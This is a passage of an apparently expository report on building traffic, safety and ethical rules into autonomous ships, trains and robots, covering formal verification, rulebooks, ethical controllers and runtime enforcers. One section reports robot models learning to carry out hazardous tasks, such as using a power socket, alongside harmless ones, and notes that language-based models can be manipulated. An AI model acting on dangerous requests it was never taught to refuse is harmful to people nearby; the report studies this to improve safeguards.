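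Zhang and colleagues describe a system that combines such degrees for distance, relative speed and the ship's ability to manoeuvre. It produces a recommendation, such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a level of confidence. An operator on shore can probably follow this more easily than a formula. Researchers also use fuzzy logic to judge a ship's conduct afterwards. Bakdi and Vanem (2022), in *Fullest COLREGs Evaluation Using Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Decision-Making Analysis*, apply it to complex situations. The thesis *Verification of a collision avoidance algorithm in open sea and full visibility* uses it to give a collision avoidance system one overall score in encounters with several ships.

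Engineers who use fuzzy logic still have to choose numbers. To define "close", they choose two distances and a curve between them instead of one threshold. Somebody also has to choose the score at which a ship counts as compliant, because a court or a safety inspector has to decide whether it complied.

Temporal logic can also express degrees of compliance. The version that Müller and colleagues use calculates a robustness value, which is positive if the ship complied and negative if it did not. They convert each margin into seconds so that angles and distances can be compared. For example, a ship that has turned only 15 of the required 20 degrees by the deadline would need almost 6 more seconds at its fastest turning rate of 0.86 degrees per second, so the turn scores about −6. Because the score shows both whether the ship complied and how badly it missed the requirement, temporal logic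 is the better choice for a rule that somebody has to enforce, while fuzzy logic is more useful for advising an operator.

### Ships that learn the rules

Both teams used their formulas to train simulated ships by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Krasowski and Althoff created 2,000 dangerous encounters between two ships and kept 30% for testing. They compared software penalized only for collisions, software that also received a reward based on the COLREGs, and software restricted by a filter to actions verified against the formal rules.

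| Software | Reached its destination | Collided | Rule violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward based on the COLREGs | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Trained with the filter | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Reward based on the COLREGs, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

The reward made little difference to safety. The filter prevented every violation and collision, but when the researchers added it only after training, the ships reached their destination about half as often, probably because they ended up in situations they had rarely met before. A factory robot whose actions will be filtered should therefore learn with the filter switched on.

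The filter prevents violations by design, but the absence of collisions is a test result. Both apply only under the study's assumptions, which include open water, one other ship and perfect knowledge of that ship's position. Krasowski and Althoff also tested the software on 49 encounters from real traffic off the US coast in January 2019. Without the filter, 0.41% of these runs (about 2 out of 490) ended in a collision. With the filter, none did, but a difference of two is too small to show much.

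Müller and colleagues looked for harder tests. Their software searches for encounters in which the ship under training breaks the give-way rule although the other ship obeys its own rules, and then trains the ship on those encounters. They tested the results on 10,000 random and 10,000 deliberately difficult encounters:

| | Ordinary training | Training on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests, all trips | 95.7% compliant | 96–97% |
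| Random tests, only trips where the rule applied | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Difficult tests, only trips where the rule applied | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Reached destination in random tests | 75.1% | 44–47% |

The first two rows differ because an "if... then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. A ship that never has to give way therefore complies on every trip (vacuous compliance). After ordinary training, the rule applied on only 21% of the random trips, so a failure rate of more than one in five on those trips had little effect on the overall figure. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule applied.

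With better compliance, the ships reached their destination much less often. Even then, they broke the rule in more than a quarter of the difficult encounters where it applied. Müller and colleagues suggest combining their training with a filter.

A planner can also follow the rules without machine learning. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision with a nearby ship and uses the COLREGs to determine which side to pass on. It widens the range of forbidden velocities to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed, and treats shallow water as another obstacle. It then chooses the permitted velocity closest to the one it would otherwise have used. The paper demonstrates the planner in simulated encounters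 with several ships.

If no permitted velocity is left, the planner stops the ship. The COLREGs allow a ship to stop to avoid a collision or gain time, but its inertia may keep it from stopping in time. Stopping can also confuse another ship that expects this one to hold its speed.

### Several ships, and departures that the rules require

The COLREGs assign the give-way and stand-on roles to pairs of ships. Suppose ship B is overtaking ship A, so A must hold its course, while ship C approaches from starboard, so A must also give way. A cannot do both. Human officers handle such conflicts with judgement and the radio, but Krasowski and Althoff find nothing in the COLREGs that settles them. They and Müller and colleagues therefore limit their work to two ships. Krasowski and Althoff think regulators must close this gap before anyone can prove that a ship complies in heavier traffic.

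Rule 2 makes complete formalisation even harder. It recognises special circumstances that "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under the same rule, nothing in the COLREGs excuses neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires. A ship could therefore satisfy every formula and still be at fault for not slowing down when any competent officer would have.

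Krasowski and Althoff formalise part of this with an emergency rule that takes priority over the others. The software predicts every position that the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds. If any of these positions overlaps with the ship's own path, the ship makes an emergency manoeuvre until the danger is over. The researchers had to design this manoeuvre themselves because the COLREGs do not define what minimises the risk, and they acknowledge that they cannot verify that their manoeuvre does. A stand-on ship must hold its course until the emergency begins, so the formal version drops the permission to act earlier.

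In most emergencies the ship steers behind the other one's stern. If the other ship is crossing from the left and fails to give way, this means turning to port. But under the COLREGs, a stand-on ship that uses its permission to act early should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, because the other ship may belatedly turn to starboard and the two would then turn towards each other. Whether the manoeuvre breaks this rule depends on whether three minutes before a possible collision still counts as early. The tests would have been unlikely to expose the danger, because the other ship either kept a nearly constant course or followed a recorded one. An experienced captain would probably have spotted the problem by reading the formulas, which is a good reason to have practitioners review them.

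### The Code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted its first code for ships that operate by remote control or autonomously, the Code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The code has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It supplements the existing conventions, so ships that use it must still comply with IMO's mandatory rules.

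The Code is goal-based. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship classification society DNV, says the Code defines goals, functional requirements that serve them, and the performance expected for each requirement. It covers single autonomous functions even if a crew is on board for other work, and approval requires a risk assessment. A goal-based code suits a fast-changing technology, since a rule about a particular sensor would soon be out of date, but it is unlikely to settle how many degrees make a turn "readily apparent". Designers will probably have to propose such values and convince the ship's flag state authorities, and two states could accept different ones.

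A human master, who may be on shore, remains responsible for the ship at all times and must be able to intervene. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a tension between the Code's definition of autonomous functions as working without human involvement and its requirement for human oversight. She analysed an advanced draft, which noted the contradiction but did not resolve it. Requiring a human master at least makes clear who is answerable, but a master supervising several ships from shore may not notice a problem in time.

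The route to a mandatory code has several steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | IMO's safety committee is due to set up a working group to plan an experience-building phase |
| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory code from the voluntary one and the experience gained |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO expects to adopt it |
| 1 January 2032 | It enters into force |

DNV notes that 2032 is the earliest date and that the committee may revise the timetable. IMO can also adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete, and the binding rules could then rest on less evidence than planned.

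### What factories can take from the case

The structure of the give-way formula also works well for vehicles. If the site's rules give forklifts priority over the parts robot at crossings, the requirement could be: "If the robot and a forklift have been on course to meet at a crossing for 0.5 seconds, the robot shall halve its speed within 1 more second and be off the collision course within 2." Halving its speed shows the forklift driver that the robot is giving way, as a large turn does at sea. With the braking figures used earlier, the robot can halve its full speed in 0.7 seconds.

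The values must be based on conditions in the hall, however. Ships on the open sea can often detect each other from kilometres away, but shelves may hide a forklift until it is close. If the robot's scanner covers only 6 metres of the forklift lane and forklifts drive at 3 metres per second, the robot has 2 seconds of warning. The requirement allows it 2.5 seconds in total, so the robot could comply and still be hit. It would have to slow down before the corner, or the forklifts would have to transmit their positions.

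The factory should also report compliance only for encounters where the rule applied. If the robot passes a crossing 1,000 times, meets a forklift 50 times and fails to give way 10 times, it complies on 99% of its passes but in only 80% of the encounters.

In some ways the factory has an easier task than a shipping company. Its robot can stop within 1.2 seconds, so it can usually give way by stopping. The factory can also amend its own traffic rules within days, for example to specify who goes first when three vehicles arrive together, while a change to the COLREGs needs international agreement.

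The stand-on role does not carry over to people on foot. At sea, trained officers on both ships know the rules, and a heavy ship cannot change direction quickly, so others can reasonably predict that it will hold its course for several minutes. A worker can turn round in one step, and a visiting lorry driver does not know the hall's priority rules. Neither has a duty to keep walking straight so that a robot can predict their path. The parts robot should therefore use give-way rules only with vehicles that have trained drivers, and keep its safety distances around everyone else.

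## Deciding what to do when rules conflict or none applies

Checks at the design stage can find many conflicts between rules, but some remain. A ship that has to hold its course for one vessel and give way to another will break a rule whatever it does, and the COLREGs do not specify which one. Sometimes no rule applies at all. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance how the machine will choose, and has four main options:

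| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking of all rules | Predictable and easy to check afterwards | Somebody has to rank every pair, and a tiny breach of a high rule outweighs any breach of a lower one |
| Partial ranking | Nobody has to rank rules without a good reason | Several choices may remain open |
| Weighing predicted consequences | Works in situations that nobody foresaw | Only as good as the predictions and the definition of harm |
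| Handing over to a person | Somebody with judgement decides and is answerable | The person may be slow or misread the situation |

### Two railways that changed their rules in opposite directions

Ethicists call a decision duty-based (deontological) if it follows from a rule, and consequence-based (consequentialist) if it is made by choosing the option with the best predicted outcome. Tunnel fires show why an engineer might want both kinds of decision.

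In November 1972, the dining car of a Japanese night express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel. According to *Suffocation deaths in rail tunnel*, the driver stopped in the middle of the tunnel to uncouple the car. The Press (1972) reported at least 29 deaths. Three years earlier, another train had caught fire in the same tunnel, but its driver kept going until it was outside, and nobody was hurt. The railway later changed the instruction in its manual from stopping at once to driving out of the tunnel.

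Eurotunnel made the opposite change after a fire in the Channel Tunnel in 1996. Its policy had been to drive burning trains out of the tunnel, but the train that caught fire developed a fault and had to stop 19 kilometres in. Everyone survived by escaping into a service tunnel, which is connected to the railway by passages every 375 metres. The policy now is to stop a burning train and evacuate it. Each rule is sensible for its own tunnel but could kill people in the other.

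A single manual can contain conflicting rules. JR Hokkaido's manual required drivers to leave a tunnel in an emergency, but to stop immediately if a light warned of overheating. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that after a train filled with smoke in a tunnel, the company said its staff had followed the manual properly, but admitted problems with the evacuation procedures.

### The ethical controller step by step

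Trentesaux and Karnouskos point out that even a plain rule such as "emergency stop in case of fire" doesn't specify exactly where to stop. They value duty-based rules because these show after an accident what the machine should have done, which helps establish who is responsible. Weighing consequences works better for unexpected situations, but it can lead to decisions that society rejects or that are hard to explain to experts. Someone also has to choose whether to count consequences over seconds, days or years.

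Their ethical controller uses rules first and weighs consequences where the rules run out:

1. A classifier compares each event, together with the machine's current state, with the combinations that the designers listed.
2. If the combination is on the list and poses no ethical risk, the controller uses ordinary control with a safety filter, such as a cap on speed (strategy 1).
3. If the combination is on the list but poses an ethical risk, the controller applies duty-based rules. If these leave several options or none, it compares consequences (strategy 2).
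4. If the combination is not on the list, the controller compares the consequences of a few default behaviours (strategy 3).
5. To compare consequences, it tries each option on a digital twin, a simulation of the real system fed with its live data.
6. Before acting on such a comparison, it logs the decision and how it reached it.

The designers review the log later. They can add a new situation to the list, with its own rule, and send the update to every machine in a fleet. Trentesaux and Karnouskos want the controller to use strategy 3 as rarely as possible. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a related approach for robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit rules.

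The classifier is the weak point, because it has to recognise events the designers did not plan for. If they listed the event only as "fire", two simultaneous fires would match it, and the controller would apply the rule for a single fire.

### The burning train and the burning plant

Trentesaux and Karnouskos tested the idea in two simulations. In the first, a driverless train with 90 passengers detects a fire while in a tunnel. The designers foresaw this and wrote three permissible rules, so strategy 2 applies. The twin simulates how the fire spreads and how passengers move through the coaches and escape.

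| Where the train stops | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 63 | 27 |
| At the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| 300 metres beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |

The train stops at the end of the tunnel. In the second simulation, two fires break out at the same time in a plant with 37 workers. The designers planned for only one fire, so strategy 3 applies and the twin tests four default behaviours.

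| What the plant does | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds the alarm and opens all doors | 28 | 9 |
| Sounds the alarm and sends everyone to the west exit | 32 | 5 |
| Sounds the alarm and sends everyone to the east exit | 12 | 25 |
| Sounds the alarm and sends everyone to the north exit | 21 | 16 |

The plant recommends the west exit. Trentesaux and Karnouskos conclude that leaving such mechanisms out of a design can lead to deaths, but they warn against taking the figures literally, because the fire model is simple and unrealistic and the simulated people react only to what is around them.

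The model also counts a person as dead above a certain temperature and alive below it, which leaves out smoke. Including smoke could change the ranking of the options, since smoke overcame most of the people taken to hospital after the Hokuriku fire.

The study gives one figure for each option, without error bars. If every passenger had the same independent chance of dying, a result of 6 or 7 deaths would typically vary by two or three from run to run, so the one-death difference between the last two options for the train is far too small to choose between them. Stopping immediately looks worse, because a gap of about 20 deaths is hard to explain by chance. The plant's result is less certain. The west exit leads to only four fewer deaths than the plain alarm, and by the same calculation that difference would typically vary by about three. Deaths in a real fire tend to cluster, so the true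 variation is probably larger.

The simulation assumes that all workers obey. If half of them ignored the advice and ran to the nearest exit, recommending the west exit would probably save about two more people than the alarm alone, rather than four more. If a faulty sensor made the controller recommend the east exit, 16 more people would die than with the alarm alone. If the controller always recommended either west or east, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than the alarm. Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledge that a faulty sensor could make the situation worse.

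The only criterion is the number of deaths. Sending everyone to the west exit saves the most people, but it could kill a worker who would have survived by using the nearest door. By that criterion the result is still an improvement, and many people would want to discuss that before a fire. The controller also never evaluated sending different workers to different exits, because nobody had put that option on the list of default behaviours.

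Simulation also takes time. A train at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, which is the distance between the second and third options. Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest training the system in advance on many situations to shorten the delay.

A machine that keeps recalculating can also fail to settle on an action. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes a robot that simulates about 30 possible actions every half second and scores how dangerous each outcome is. It reliably kept a second robot, standing in for a person, out of a danger zone. But when two such robots headed for danger, it often dithered between them. In 14 of 33 trials it took so long that it saved neither, according to Gizmodo. An evacuation system with this fault could send workers back and forth between exits. It should keep to its first recommendation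 unless another becomes clearly better.

### Ranking the rules in a rulebook

Ranking the rules avoids most of this prediction for conflicts that designers can foresee. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed one such method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule assigns an outcome a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of these rules and their priorities. It excludes no outcome completely, because the machine still has to choose the least bad one when all of them are bad.

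Some priorities are easy to set. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example that avoiding a collision matters more than using turn signals correctly. Other pairs can remain unranked. The rulebook then compares two outcomes x and y as follows:

**x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less.**

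Suppose a pallet blocks the parts robot's lane on the way to bench 12. The safety distance ranks first and driving time last. Two other rules rank between them, but nobody has ranked those two against each other: stay out of the pedestrian aisle, and let nobody wait more than 10 minutes for parts.

| Option | Safety distance short by | Distance in pedestrian aisle | Wait beyond 10 minutes | Driving time |
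|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: squeeze past the pallet | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 min | 40 s |
| B: short detour | 0 m | 15 m | 0 min | 50 s |
| C: long detour | 0 m | 25 m | 0 min | 60 s |
| D: wait until someone moves the pallet | 0 m | 0 m | 6 min | 40 s |

A ranks below all the others because it is the only option that breaks the top rule. C ranks below B because it involves more time in the aisle and has no advantage over B. Of the remaining two, B is worse for pedestrians and D is worse for the worker at bench 12, and neither of the rules protecting them outranks the other. D's shorter driving time does not make it preferable, because a benefit under a lower rule cannot make up for breaking a higher one.

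If the factory ranks the aisle rule above the waiting rule, the robot waits. If the ranking is reversed, it takes the short detour. The factory could also put both rules on the same level and add up the breaches, counting each minute of waiting as *c* metres in the aisle. B then scores 15 and D scores 6*c*, so the robot takes the detour if *c* is more than 2.5. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that weighted sums and strict rankings are both special cases of a rulebook.

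A weighted sum should not include the safety distance, because a long enough delay could then justify driving too close to a worker. A strict ranking has the opposite problem. If keeping the aisle clear ranks first, the robot will make a worker wait all morning rather than put one wheel 10 centimetres into the aisle. The aisle rule can prevent this by counting only intrusions beyond a tolerance, such as half a metre. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) offers a graded alternative by translating SLEEC rules into fuzzy logic to handle softer dilemmas.

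Full rankings are convenient for software. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires any two rules to be either ranked or equal, so that each rule gets a priority number. Ranking many rules is demanding, however. Censi and colleagues used about 15 in their cars, but estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Comparing 200 rules individually would require 19,900 comparisons.

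### Ships with a partial ranking

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) applies a partial ranking to encounters between several ships. Its legal guideline puts avoiding collisions above the give-way and stand-on duties, as the COLREGs do, but does not rank those two duties against each other. Software uses this guideline to work out each ship's priorities in any encounter. Shipping companies can add their own goals, such as a short route, but only below the legal ones.

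The software then looks for a set of courses in which no ship could do better, by its own ranking, by changing course alone. The researchers simulated seven encounters:

| Encounter | Ships | Duties broken |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing, one ship fishing | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle, one ship fishing | 3 | 1 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 |
| Ships of different classes | 4 | 5 |
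| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 2 |

No ships collided. The rules conflicted in the fifth encounter, where one ship had to hold its course and give way at the same time. Two ships broke a stand-on duty in that encounter, and every ship that had to give way did so.

The software also checks whether each breach was forced, meaning that the ship could not have reduced it without doing worse on a rule that ranks higher or has not been ranked against the one it broke. All 13 breaches were forced. An inspector would find this more useful than a list of violations, but the standard is fairly lenient. If a ship breaks its stand-on duty to improve slightly on its give-way duty, the breach can count as forced because nobody has ranked the two duties.

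Someone still has to choose between the remaining solutions. Lercher and colleagues use a score that first minimises collisions and then adds up the breaches of both duties across all ships, scaled to similar sizes. The partial ranking therefore only postpones weighing the duties against each other, and whoever designs the score has considerable influence over the choice.

Rankings are easier to amend safely than weights. Lercher and colleagues prove that adding a priority can only remove solutions from the legal set. There is no such guarantee when a weight is changed. When they ranked duties by class of ship, so that fishing vessels came before ordinary powered ones, the number of legal solutions in one triangle encounter fell from 92 to 50. In all 42 removed solutions, a powered ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

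These results come from simulations in which each ship chose from a limited set of courses and committed to one before the encounter began. With more courses available, some forced breaches might be avoidable. The exhaustive search also becomes much slower with each additional ship, so it is not yet suitable for a real vessel.

### Can any set of rules be complete?

Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue that designers cannot list every combination of event and state. This seems right, since a machine with only 25 yes-or-no measures can encounter more than 33 million combinations. But one rule can cover millions of them. For example, the parts robot has to stop before it reaches a person, whatever the other 24 measures show. A catch-all rule, such as "if no other rule applies, stop", would give the machine an answer in every situation, but some of those answers would be bad. The same rule would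 have stopped the burning train in the Hokuriku Tunnel.

A better argument is that rules can refer only to things somebody thought of. If nobody considered gas leaks, the parts robot has no gas sensor and its rules don't mention gas. It will treat a hall full of gas like any other hall, and its classifier will not flag anything unusual. Checking more combinations of the existing measures would never reveal the problem.

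One reply is that rules can be incomplete as long as people can override and amend them. In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, much as the response in a SLEEC rule holds unless a defeater applies. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in this way, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives a learning agent default rules with priorities. New exceptions would come from the controller's log. A fleet would collect them faster, since a situation that one robot meets once in 1,000 working days, or about every four years, would arise every two weeks in a fleet of 100.

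This reply relies on repairing the rules quickly, since they will never be complete. That is reasonable for frequent, minor problems such as the blocked lane. It is much less reassuring for fires, because somebody may die before the designers learn anything, and the log contains only what the sensors detected. For rare and serious events, designers should get their cases from drills, simulations and accidents elsewhere. They also have to recheck the whole rule set after adding an exception, because the exception may conflict with an existing rule.

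### When to hand over to a person

A person can notice the smell of gas even if no rule mentions it. But Trentesaux and Karnouskos think that handing over control to people in critical situations is at most a temporary solution, because they may react slowly, have too little time or misjudge the situation. In the Channel Tunnel fire, for example, the control centre's staff were overwhelmed, and the extra ventilation ran for several minutes with its fan blades set wrongly while smoke entered the passengers' coach. The MASS Code for ships, by contrast, requires that a human master always be able to intervene.

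What the machine should do depends largely on whether it can wait safely. The parts robot usually can, so its requirement could be: "If no rule applies or the ranking leaves several options, the robot shall stop, show the supervisor the options and wait for a choice. If it is blocking an exit route during an alarm, it shall follow the evacuation rules without waiting." The supervisor can then send someone to move the pallet. A burning train can't wait, so its operator has to decide before the journey what the train will do in each tunnel.

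### Who has the authority to set the ranking

The ranking of rules determines who is worse off when they conflict, and the company that builds the machine has an interest in that ranking. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues simulated a car that cannot avoid a collision. If the software treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If the software treats collisions for which the car is at fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits a vehicle driving on the wrong side. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but leads to a harder impact.

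One argument for it is that the driver in the opposite lane did nothing wrong. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. They would leave the remaining priorities to manufacturers. Lercher and colleagues similarly let regulators set the legal ranking, which companies can refine but not reverse.

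A factory could divide authority the same way. The law puts the safety distance first, and no works agreement can change that, partly because visitors have no say in the agreement. The manufacturer can decide how much driving time matters. Whether the pedestrian aisle or the waiting time takes priority affects only people who work in the hall, so the employer and the works council should decide that together.

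If they cannot agree and leave the two rules unranked, the software still has to pick an option, and it may take whichever comes first in its code. It would be better for the robot to ask the supervisor each time and log the answer. After three months, both sides would have a list of real cases to negotiate over and a count of how often the worker at bench 12 had to wait.

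## Building the rules into the machine

Once the factory has agreed on its rules and their ranking, an engineer has to decide which part of the robot will carry out each one. A limit on contact force has to work within milliseconds and almost never fail, while a rule about politeness can be slower and less reliable. A norm can go in five places:

| Place | Assurance | Norms it can express | How it fails |
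|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Strongest, because engineers can check a small program exhaustively | A few fixed limits on distance, speed and force | It stops the robot where standing still is harmful, or a sensor misses something |
| Planner | Good, if its picture of the surroundings is right | Routes, priorities, passing distances | A prediction is wrong, or no permitted plan exists |
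| Training data or rewards | Only a failure rate measured in tests | Customs that people can demonstrate but not define | The robot meets a situation unlike its training |
| Separate enforcer | Strong for the written rules, if its inputs are right | Duties with conditions, exceptions and deadlines | A rule is missing, or the response comes too late |
| Written instructions to a language-based model | Only a failure rate, which can change with each new model | Almost anything that people can put into words | The model misreads the instruction or the scene, or somebody manipulates it |

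### Hard limits in the safety controller

A safety controller can override everything else on a robot. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a prototype for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software is unverified and can produce unsafe movements when a sensor reading or position estimate is wrong. A separate program therefore monitors the laser scanner and follows a single rule, to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A software switch normally passes the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels, but replaces them with zero after a stop signal.

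The program is so small that the researchers could check everything it might do. They proved that whenever it registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a model of the switch sends only zero-speed commands after a stop signal.

However, "eventually" sets no deadline, because the checking tool could not handle explicit times. The program also registers the robot as stopped as soon as it sends the stop command, so the proof covers the decision to stop but not the braking. With the reaction and braking figures used earlier, the parts robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving at 0.2 metres per second or less. An engineer would have to verify the stopping distance separately.

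In a simulated waste store, the safety stop triggered so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still triggered several times afterward. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. The prototype's two systems shared a scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. The researchers want to separate them eventually. They also point out that a robot that stops near a hazard is not necessarily safe.

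### Constraints in the planner

A planner chooses the robot's route and speed in advance, so it can often comply with a norm without an abrupt stop. The ship planner and the rulebooks described earlier work this way. A planner can also treat a norm as a preference. For example, it could count every metre in the pedestrian aisle as three extra seconds of driving, so that the robot uses the aisle only when this saves a lot of time.

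The assurance depends on the planner's information. The nuclear robot's navigation software was already planning routes around obstacles, and the safety stop still had to intervene repeatedly. Every option may also break a constraint, so the planner needs a ranking of the rules or a fallback. Planners are well suited to norms about where and when to drive, but a norm that protects people from injury also needs a hard limit.

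### Training data and rewards

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It learns from demonstrations, so engineers can try to teach it norms through the examples they choose. This approach is attractive for customs that nobody can define precisely, such as how to hand someone a tool.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that learn only from harmless tasks will avoid harmful ones. They built pairs of simulated household tasks that require the same movement. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. The researchers trained four models on the harmless versions only. As the models got better at these, they also carried out the dangerous versions more often. In one pouring task, the π0 model's success rate rose from 0% to 24% on the harmless version and from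 0% to 18% on the version with electronics. The researchers found the same pattern on a real robot arm.

The models had learned how to pour but not when to refuse. Similarly, a parts robot trained on thousands of good deliveries could learn to set a box on a bench without learning to wait if a worker's hand is there.

Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. They first added demonstrations of refusals to the training, but the models learned superficial patterns and failed when the harmless and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. They then had a separate vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text, check the robot's actions, but it had its own blind spots.

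Training can work better for a narrow norm. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave a model 200 pictures, each with a physical limit such as the heaviest load the robot can lift. The model had to point to the objects the robot could handle. They trained it to check each object against the limit, then penalised it for pointing at a forbidden one. It broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with. But pointing is much easier than lifting, and a lower failure rate does not guarantee that the model will stay within the limit next time.

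### A separate enforcer

An enforcer is software that watches a running robot and steps in when a rule requires it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built one for SLEEC rules and called it SLEEC@run.time. The robot keeps its own planning software, and the enforcer works in a continuous loop:

1. **Monitoring.** It collects sensor data and translates it into the conditions that the rules use. For example, a reading of 27 °C becomes "the room is too warm", because the limit is 26 °C.
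2. **Analysis.** It finds the rules whose conditions hold.
3. **Planning.** It works out which obligations follow, with any delay or deadline.
4. **Execution.** It translates the obligations into tasks for the robot, which carries them out ahead of anything else it had planned.

The robot has to be in a stable condition before it switches tasks. The parts robot, for instance, should not drive off while its arm is holding a box over a bench.

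**The rule model.** The rules take the form of an Abstract State Machine, a mathematical model of a program in which conditions determine what changes at each step. A rule with two exceptions becomes three cases:

```
if trigger and not exception1                 then default response
if trigger and exception1 and not exception2  then response 1
if trigger and exception1 and exception2      then response 2
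```

Troquard and colleagues read a later exception as counting only if the earlier ones hold, which can have unwelcome results. One of the researchers' rules covers a patient who is not ready for a meal. The robot reminds the patient to eat, or gently wakes them if they are asleep. If the patient is in dreaming (REM) sleep, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse. The last exception is that the robot alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. As formalised, this exception applies only if the patient is also in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. For a similar rule about exercise, De Sanctis and colleagues say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. That is a reasonable division of labour, but somebody has to make sure that the ordinary software does so.

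**Scopes.** A scope limits a rule to a context, such as mealtimes or training sessions, and the model adds it to the rule's trigger. The parts robot could have one scope for evacuations and another for the night shift. Scopes make a long list of rules easier to review. The fire warden, for example, needs to read only the evacuation rules and those that always apply.

**Changing the rules.** To add a rule, an engineer writes it down, and software translates the new rule set into a model. Before using the model, the engineer can check it for contradictory commands and for rules that never apply. The system can then load it while the robot is running, without changing the robot's own software. This works only if the new rule refers to conditions and actions the system already has. If the parts robot's monitor cannot recognise a forklift, an engineer has to add that ability before the robot can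 follow a rule about forklifts. The factory also needs to control who can load rules, for example by requiring the second signature that the workers' representatives asked for.

### The nine rules and their tests

The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Four of the rules cover more than medical care:

- At the start of a session, the robot greets patients in their own language and closes the door if they care about privacy. If the room is too warm, it asks permission to leave the door open.
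- It encourages a patient who complains of being tired, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence.
- It shares medical data only with authorised people and with the patient's consent, and otherwise explains its refusal.
- If a patient asks for food between meals, it explains why they have to wait. If their blood sugar is low, it brings an approved snack and informs a nurse.

Four academic experts reviewed the rules in interviews and found them mostly clear and correct, but proposed a new rule and several changes. They disagreed about the rule on medical data. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it only as a legal requirement. All four had published research on SLEEC rules and worked in fields related to computer science, so they were well suited to finding flaws in the logic, but no patient or nurse took part in the review.

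De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions. The test software supplied the conditions directly, so the robot did not have to perceive anything. The enforcer chose the expected response every time, but the researchers had derived those responses from the same reading of the rules, so the tests could not have revealed a fault like the one in the mealtime rule. The tests are useful evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right.

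The enforcer ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi to a small wheeled robot. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average to respond to a change in conditions, and never more than 104. Evaluating the rules accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds, and communication and other processing took up the rest.

To see how evaluation time grows with the size of the rule set, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, where a clause is either a default rule or an exception. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so twice as many clauses took about four times as long. It stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of up to roughly 300 clauses. The care robot's nine rules have 23 clauses, so a factory with a few dozen rules should have no difficulty.

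The test on a real humanoid robot, called ARI, was much smaller. It covered one rule, which has the robot show the next exercise unless the patient has stopped early despite encouragement. In that case, the robot asks on its screen how to continue. ARI chose the right response, but the prototype did not yet support delays or deadlines. That is a serious gap for a factory, because many of the parts robot's rules depend on a deadline.

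### Robot constitutions

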